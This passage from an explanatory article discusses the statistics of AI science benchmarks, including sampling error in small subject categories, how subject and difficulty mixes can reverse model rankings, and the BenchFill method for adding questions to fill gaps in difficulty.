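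One safeguard is to have every annotator rate a shared set of questions, called anchor items. If annotator P gives the anchor items an average difficulty of 2.5 and annotator Q gives them 3.0, Q probably tends to give higher ratings, and analysts can allow for this when they compare the fields that P and Q rated separately. A statistical model like item response theory, with annotators in place of test-takers, can estimate each annotator's tendency to rate high or low together with each question's difficulty. This is better than subtracting half a level from all of Q's ratings, because the steps between levels may not be equal.

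Anchor items have to be questions that all the annotators understand, which for QuantumBench would probably mean introductory quantum mechanics. They therefore can't reveal a bias that an annotator has only in their own specialty. For example, a string theorist may rate introductory questions just as other physicists do but underrate the difficulty of string theory questions, because long familiarity makes the methods seem obvious.

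Scores are easier to compare across subjects when raters overlap. An annotator who knows both optics and quantum chemistry can rate questions from both fields by the same personal standard. If no annotator knows both of the fields being compared, a chain of annotators can link them. For example, to link quantum mechanics and quantum chemistry, one annotator could rate quantum mechanics and optics while another rates optics and quantum chemistry. Their ratings of the same optics questions would show how their standards compare.

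Each link in a chain of annotators adds some error. If two annotators share 30 questions and the differences between their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 levels, the estimated gap between their standards has a standard error of 0.8/√30, or about 0.15 levels. Two such links have a combined standard error of about 0.21 levels. If a field's only annotator rates no questions from other fields, that field can't be linked to the others. QuantumBench's annotators probably overlapped on many questions, but checking their standards would require the individual ratings, not just the medians.

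The same models answer questions in every field, so item response theory could use their answers to put all the questions on one scale without relying on annotators. But the answers can't show whether a subject's questions are harder or models are worse at that subject. If every model does worse in optics than in quantum mechanics, both explanations fit equally well.

This is a practical problem for QuantumBench because older models struggled with its verbal descriptions of lenses. An analysis based only on models would treat the optics questions as difficult and adjust the optics scores upward, hiding a real weakness. Physics students who had recently taken courses in both fields would be a better basis for comparison. If the students did equally well in both and models did worse in optics, the lower scores would reflect a weakness in the models.

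### Eighteen questions on nuclear physics

Even a perfectly adjusted score is unreliable if it comes from too few questions. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

*m* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 5 points either way for the 212 questions on quantum mechanics, 6 for optics, 14 for string theory and 18 for the 18 questions on nuclear physics. The formula is imprecise for very small samples, but its estimates are roughly right. Each nuclear physics question is worth 5.6 points, so a model can't score exactly 80% in that subject. The nearest possible scores are 78% (14 correct) and 83% (15 correct).

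The margin reflects chance in which questions the benchmark includes. The model might score higher or lower on another 18 nuclear physics exercises from the same lecturer. Comparing two fields means combining both margins. If a model scores around 80% in quantum mechanics and nuclear physics, the gap between the two scores would have to be about 19 points (√(5.4² + 18.5²)) before chance became an unlikely explanation.

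On a chart of all nine fields, the fields with the fewest questions will therefore often have the highest and lowest scores, even for a model that is equally good at all of them. Minami and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between models in string theory, quantum field theory and nuclear physics, and attributed this to the advanced knowledge and reasoning these fields demand. The small number of questions may be part of the reason in nuclear physics and string theory, but that explanation is weaker for quantum field theory, which has 107 questions.

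Comparing two models within a field is more precise because both answer the same questions. Suppose one model gets 170 of the 212 quantum mechanics questions right and another gets 159, a gap of 5.2 points. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the gap would be about eight points. But on shared questions, only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If only the stronger model is right on 18 questions and only the weaker one on 7, the margin is about 4.6 points, and the lead is probably real. This added precision also supports Minami and colleagues' advice to compare models within fields. Comparisons in the smallest fields are still unreliable, though, because two models may disagree on only a handful of questions.

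Dividing a benchmark into smaller subjects makes the problem worse. SciPredict, a benchmark of experimental predictions from Sehwag and colleagues, has 405 questions in 33 subdomains, such as polymer chemistry and plant biology, or about 12 questions per subdomain. A model with 20% accuracy, which is typical on this benchmark, would have a margin of error of 22 points in a subdomain of average size, more than the score itself.

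### Four right answers against nine

Early results from Humanity's Last Exam show how easy it is to read too much into subject scores. Phan and colleagues tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the text-only questions. Both models date from January 2025 and are far behind current ones. Overall, o3-mini led by 13.4% to 8.5%. The table shows their scores by subject, along with each subject's share of the whole benchmark, including questions with images:

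| Subject | Share of benchmark | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Physics | 9% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Other | 9% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Chemistry | 7% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Engineering | 4% | 6.5% | 14.5% |

The mathematics result is solid. With about 1,000 questions, the margin on the gap is around three points, and o3-mini led by 9.5.

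In engineering, DeepSeek-R1 scored more than twice as high as o3-mini, but the percentages are consistent with nine and four correct answers out of 62 text-only questions. The evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is better would be strongest if it got the same four right and five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same model one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way.

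A score on the 62 text-only engineering questions also leaves out much of the subject, because it covers only the part that needs no diagrams. The percentages for the whole benchmark are consistent with there being 111 engineering questions, so about 44% of those have images, compared with 14% of all questions.

Subject scores remain imprecise even as models improve, because each subject still has the same small number of questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports a margin of error of 1.7 points for GPT-5's overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. For the engineering questions alone, the margin at the same accuracy would be about eight points.

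A model's scores in different subjects are even harder to compare in Humanity's Last Exam than in QuantumBench, because the model filter made questions harder to get in where models were strong. OpenAI's o1 scored 10.0% on the text-only chemistry questions and 7.4% on the text-only mathematics questions, which doesn't show that it was better at chemistry. The filter included o1 and so pushed its scores towards zero in every subject. A model that was strong at mathematics and poor at chemistry could have had the same two scores.

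### How subject shares weight the total

A benchmark's overall score is an average of its subject scores, weighted by the number of questions in each subject. If subject *j* has a share *q*ⱼ of the questions and the model scores *a*ⱼ there, the total is

*T* = Σ *q*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and engineering 4%, so a ten-point gain in mathematics raises the total score by 4.1 points, while the same gain in engineering raises it by 0.4. Mathematics accounts for about four points of o3-mini's 4.9-point lead over DeepSeek-R1. If all eight subjects counted equally, o3-mini would lead by 10.0% to 8.5%. If the shares of mathematics and engineering were swapped, DeepSeek-R1 would lead by about two points, because it answered five more engineering questions correctly than o3-mini.

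Phan and colleagues deliberately emphasized mathematics because they wanted to test deep reasoning that is useful in many academic fields, and difficult mathematics problems are a reasonable way to do that. But physics, chemistry, biology and medicine together make up only 27% of the total score, which limits its use as a measure of scientific knowledge. The exact boundaries between subjects are also somewhat arbitrary, since contributors chose their own questions' subject labels.

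GPQA Diamond has a different imbalance. Its 198 questions include 93 on chemistry, 86 on physics and 19 on biology, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). Because biology makes up less than 10% of the total, a model that guessed on every biology question would score only about seven points lower overall than an otherwise equal model that got them all right. For chemistry, the difference would be about 35 points.

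The weights mattered because the models' scores differed widely by subject. The best reasoning models in the study, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 76% to 78% overall. All the reasoning models did more than 25% better in physics than in chemistry and biology. The study suggests that many physics problems need a series of fairly simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology may depend more on knowledge and on steps specific to the field, such as breaking down a reaction.

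That explanation is plausible, but the chemistry questions may simply be harder. The study couldn't check this because Diamond has no difficulty ratings for individual questions. The reasoning models also wrote more on the chemistry problems than on the others, which the study interprets as a sign that they struggled to find good solutions. But either harder questions or weaker chemistry ability would cause the same struggle. A human baseline for each subject would help, provided the physicists and chemists were about equally expert in their own fields.

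Suppose a model scores 90% in physics and 65% in both chemistry and biology. Its total would be 76% with GPQA Diamond's mix of subjects, but 71% with SciPredict's, which is 50% biology, 25% physics and 25% chemistry. This five-point difference comes only from the share of questions in each subject, but it could easily separate several models on a leaderboard.

Some questions belong to more than one subject, so a subject's share of a benchmark depends on how these questions are counted. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of biology, chemistry and materials science, 46% of the questions have labels from at least two of the three subjects. If every question is counted under each of its labels, chemistry covers 66% of the benchmark, biology 48% and materials science 33%, which adds up to more than 100%. Averaging the subject scores with these shares as weights would not give the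 overall score, because some questions would count two or three times.

The overlap also makes subjects harder to compare. Of the 363 questions with a materials label, 349 also have a chemistry label, and only 13 have the materials label alone. If a model did badly on the questions with both labels, its scores in both subjects would fall, and the 13 materials-only questions would be far too few to measure its performance in materials science separately.

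## How does the spread of difficulty shape the overall score?

A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of subjects and on its difficulty mix, which is the share of its questions at each level of difficulty. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published a mathematical theory of how the difficulty mix affects scores and measured the mix in 25 benchmarks, five of them in science. They treat a score as a model's average performance across levels of difficulty, which lets them calculate how much a different mix could change it.

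### How a ranking reverses

Give each question a difficulty *z* between 0 and 1, and let *s*(*z*) be a model's chance of answering a question of that difficulty correctly. The model's expected score on *n* questions is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*z*ᵢ)

Every question counts equally, so a range of difficulty with many questions has more influence on the score than a range with few.

Suppose model A beats model B by 4 points on easy questions (difficulty 0.2) and loses by 10 points on hard ones (0.8). If 80% of the questions are easy, A's overall lead is

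0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points

If only 20% are easy, it is

0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.2 points

so B comes out well ahead. Neither ranking is a mistake. A is the better choice for someone with mostly routine exercises, and B for someone with mostly hard problems.

To measure how far a benchmark's mix is from a target mix, the one that matters to the user, Sun and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. This is the least amount of moving that turns one mix into the other, where moving a share of the questions costs that share times the distance. Turning the mostly easy mix into the mostly hard one means moving 60% of the questions from 0.2 to 0.8, so the distance is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If *F*(*z*) is the share of the benchmark's questions with difficulty *z* or less, and *T*(*z*) is the same share in the target mix, the distance is

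*W* = ∫₀¹ |*F*(*z*) − *T*(*z*)| d*z*

Their first theorem limits how much the mix can change one model's overall lead over another. If the lead changes by at most *L* points per unit of difficulty, switching to the target mix changes the overall lead by at most *L* × *W*. In the example, A's lead falls by 14 points over 0.6 of the scale. If it falls steadily, *L* is 14/0.6 ≈ 23.3, and the limit is 23.3 × 0.36 = 8.4 points, which equals the change from 1.2 to −7.2. The example reaches the limit because every question that moves goes from where A is strongest to where it is weakest. In most real comparisons, some of the changes would cancel.

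The theorem also rules out a reversal whenever the lead under the target mix is larger than *L* × *W*. But to find *L*, you have to measure both models' accuracy at different difficulties, and you can then calculate their scores for any mix directly. So the theorem is more useful for explaining why rankings reverse than for checking whether a particular ranking will.

Real models can swap places like this. *SuperGPQA* reports the accuracy of two models from late 2024 and early 2025 on its easy, middle and hard questions:

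| | Easy | Middle | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 29% | 44% | 27% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.0% | 51.9% | 30.0% | 48.2% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 56.2% | 55.2% |

With 80% easy, 15% middle and 5% hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have led by almost three points instead of trailing by seven.

The reason may be subject rather than difficulty, though. About 95% of the hard questions are in science or engineering, compared with 45% of the easy ones, and o3-mini may simply be better at those subjects. In history, where most questions are easy, the difficulty mix alone would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a lead of about three points, but its actual lead was almost 17. The annotators also considered models' accuracy when they estimated difficulty, so they may have rated some questions hard partly because models like Claude 3.5 Sonnet got them wrong.

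### Improvements that fall between questions

Companies also use benchmarks during training to check whether a model is improving. For this purpose, Sun and colleagues measure the largest stretch of difficulty that contains no questions. If *z*₍₁₎ to *z*₍ₙ₎ are the difficulties in increasing order, and the ends of the scale are *z*₍₀₎ = 0 and *z*₍ₙ₊₁₎ = 1, the largest gap is

*G* = max (*z*₍ⱼ₊₁₎ − *z*₍ⱼ₎)

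A benchmark with no questions of difficulty between 0.40 and 0.55 cannot detect an improvement confined to that range. If training raises a model's accuracy by 30 points on questions between 0.42 and 0.52 and changes nothing else, the model's chance of success on every question in the benchmark stays the same. Repeating the test would only measure the unchanged score more precisely.

Sun and colleagues prove that this boundary is sharp. If the improvement covers a range no wider than *G*, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms. If the range is wider than *G*, it must contain at least one question, so enough repetitions will reveal the improvement.

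Detecting an improvement can take a very large number of attempts. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 percentage points on one of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, which adds 0.1 points to the overall score. The test in the proof compares results question by question. To guarantee a 95% chance of detecting the improvement with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 1,060 attempts at each question before training and the same number afterward. A more efficient test would probably need fewer.

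The worst case is also rather artificial, because the improvement has to stop abruptly at the edges of the gap. GPQA Diamond's largest gap is 0.066 wide, so its center is 0.033 from the nearest question. To stay hidden, a 20-point gain at the center would have to drop to zero within that distance, about 26 times as steeply as the change in the example with models A and B. At the rate in that example, the gain would still be about 19 points at the nearest questions. A large benchmark is more likely to miss an improvement because it has no questions on the topic than because it has none of the right difficulty.

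### How evenly spread are science questions?

Sun and colleagues used item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty from models' answers. For the 21 benchmarks that don't involve agents, they chose 12 open-weight models from across the range of Text Arena, a public leaderboard. Each model tried each science question four times. Only four small sets of mathematics contest problems got the maximum of 32 attempts per model on each question. For the agent benchmarks, they used published results from 15 to 66 models.

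Leaving out any one of the 12 models hardly changed the difficulty estimates. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation with the original difficulties never fell below 0.989. However, all 12 models could share a weakness, which this check wouldn't detect.

They then rescaled each benchmark so its easiest question was at 0 and its hardest at 1, and compared it with an even spread. Suppose a benchmark has five questions with rescaled difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. An even spread would put them at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and their average, 0.22, is the benchmark's distance from an even spread. The largest gap between neighboring questions is 0.7, from 0.3 to 1.

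| Benchmark | Questions | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 1,132 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 0.192 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 1,299 | 0.121 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| MMLU-Pro biology | 717 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.151 |
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |

ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, has the least even spread of difficulty of all 25 benchmarks. A benchmark whose questions all had a difficulty of 0.5 would be at a distance of 0.25 from an even spread. This distance doesn't show whether a benchmark has too many easy questions or too many hard ones. If one model's lead over another changed with difficulty as fast as A's lead over B, switching to an even spread could change that lead by up to 1.9 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.2 points on ScienceQA.

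The typical error of these distances is about 0.011, which is too large to tell the three MMLU-Pro subjects apart but small enough to show that GPQA Diamond is clearly more even than ScienceQA. The largest gaps are less certain, because their typical errors range from 0.017 to 0.041 across the 25 benchmarks, as large as some of the gaps in the table.

A benchmark can do well on both measures and no longer be useful. GPQA Diamond has the most even spread of the five, yet it is saturated. Rescaling always puts the hardest question at 1, even if every leading model can answer it, so neither measure can show that a benchmark needs harder questions.

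The 25 benchmarks don't include QuantumBench, Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierScience. QuantumBench's difficulty labels can't supply the missing figure, because they are only ordinal. QuantumBench's smallest subjects probably have large gaps in difficulty. If its 18 nuclear physics questions were scattered at random over the scale, the largest gap would typically be about 0.2.

### Writing questions to fill the gaps

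Sun and colleagues also developed a method called BenchFill, which adds questions in the largest gaps. It aims for the middle of a gap, where a single new question reduces the gap most:

1. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, receives four existing questions with difficulties close to the target and rewrites each one into four new versions. It also sees up to 16 other questions with their difficulties as a guide.
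2. GPT-5.4 checks the answer key of each new version.
3. The 12 models answer the versions that pass. Their abilities are already known, so their results give an estimate of each version's difficulty.
4. The new versions join the pool of examples, and the process repeats for up to eight rounds or until a question is within 0.01 of the target.

At least three human experts then check the best question for each gap. All 24 questions in the main experiment, three for each of eight benchmarks, passed this check without changes.

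Adding three questions reduced the combined length of a benchmark's three largest gaps by an average of 32.67%. Three perfectly placed questions would have reduced it by 35.06%. Rewriting randomly chosen questions the same number of times, a simpler method, reduced it by 17.52%. The best possible reduction is well below 50% because other gaps move into the top three once the largest have been halved. The reduction was 30.13% for MMLU-Pro biology, the only science benchmark in the experiment.

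Smaller gaps are useful only if they make real improvements easier to detect. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained three models, each to improve around a gap in a different 30-question mathematics contest. Scores on the original contests did not improve significantly. With one BenchFill question added to each contest, the average scores rose significantly, by 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points. Adding questions from the simpler method did not make any improvement detectable.

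These figures imply that accuracy on the added questions rose by about 72, 84 and 100 points, while the average on the original 30 rose by about one point at most. The models seem to have become much better at the added question without getting much better at others of similar difficulty. They may have learned to solve one type of problem, which the added question tested. The experiment shows that a well-chosen question can reveal an improvement, but not that it does so because of its difficulty.

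Rewriting questions is also riskier for science benchmarks than for mathematics benchmarks. Changing the gene in a biology question may require a different fact, which an expert has to confirm, whereas anyone can calculate the answer to an algebra problem with new numbers.

### Can one number describe difficulty?

Item response theory places questions on a single scale from easy to hard. Its formula assumes that the stronger of two models has the better chance on every question. If that were true, model A could never beat model B on easy questions and lose to it on hard ones, and no mix of difficulties could reverse their order.

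The mix would still affect the size of the lead. For two models whose abilities differ by one unit, the gap without guessing is 24 points on questions midway between their abilities, but only 3 points on questions 3.5 units easier than that. The lead can reverse only if results depart from the formula, which they often do. On individual GPQA Diamond questions, the weaker of two models did better than the stronger one in 25% of comparisons, though some of these results are due to chance.

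Studies of other benchmarks suggest that one dimension captures most, but not all, of the differences between models. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models and found a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science, technology and mathematics and ability in other subjects. Even so, about 22% of the top 50 models on the technical questions were not in the top 50 by overall score. The models ranged from a few million parameters to more than 180 billion, and such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely.

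*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Questions from the same subject clustered no more than they would if all the questions measured a single ability. But the models' rankings in different subjects agreed less than expected from a single ability, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 instead of about 0.68.

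Sun and colleagues tried adding a second and third dimension, but the calculations generally failed to settle on stable estimates. Because they used only 12 models, this failure is weak evidence about whether one dimension is enough.

The difficulty estimates also come from models, so they may not match what a scientist would call hard. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared model-based estimates with human difficulty levels for 500 competition mathematics problems. The median estimate generally rose from level 1 to level 5, with exceptions in geometry and intermediate algebra, and the estimates varied more at the higher levels. A university that wants a test with equal numbers of undergraduate and graduate problems therefore can't simply choose them by their positions on the scale.

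### When 0.8 is not 0.8

Each benchmark has its own scale, so a difficulty of 0.8 means only that a question is four fifths of the way from that benchmark's easiest question to its hardest. A ScienceQA question at 0.8 may well be easier than a GPQA Diamond question at 0.2.

A single extreme question can also change the whole scale. Removing the hardest of the five questions in the earlier example would move the other four to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The distance from an even spread would fall from 0.22 to 0.08, even though the four questions themselves would not change.

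A common scale would solve this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places models and whole benchmarks on one scale, even when the models have taken different tests. The 12 models in the study of difficulty mixes answered questions from all 21 non-agent benchmarks, so researchers could use their results to place individual questions on one scale too. This would require assuming that a model's ability is the same in chemistry as in programming.

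Zhou and colleagues use 18 rating scales on which a level means the same thing in every benchmark. They found that the questions in three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, cover only a narrow range of demands on that ability. Rating each question only against the easiest and hardest questions in its own benchmark would hide this.

### Why an even spread is only a default

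Sun and colleagues argue that an even spread of difficulty is the safest target for someone who doesn't know where two models differ. Suppose one model leads by 30 points on the easier half of the scale and trails by 20 on the harder half, for an average lead of 5 points. A test with an even spread shows that average lead, while a test with only hard questions shows a deficit of 20. They prove that every other target can also understate the average lead, depending on where the models differ.

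The result also depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. Questions that are evenly spread by the odds of success are generally not evenly spread by the time they take to solve, so choosing another equally reasonable scale would give a different "neutral" test.

A test for ranking the strongest models needs many questions near the limit of their ability. If guessing plays no part, about five questions that a model answers correctly 95% of the time provide as much information about its ability as one that it answers correctly half the time. According to the forum post *a benchmark is a sensor*, more varied questions let a benchmark measure a wider range of ability, but less precisely. In the post's simplified calculation, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath locates a model to within about 0.75 points on Epoch AI's capability index, but a score of 95% locates it only to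 within about 4 points.

Sharma and colleagues found that their questions from Humanity's Last Exam were most informative about models of middling ability. Precision dropped sharply for the two or three strongest models. Adding more hard questions would help compare those models better than adding questions spread evenly across difficulty levels.

Reporting separate scores for easier and harder questions avoids having to choose one target. Wang and colleagues similarly report separate scores for the Olympiad and research parts of FrontierScience. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the research part. Its combined score on the 160 public questions would have been 57.5%, because 100 of them are Olympiad problems. With equal numbers of each, it would have been 51%.
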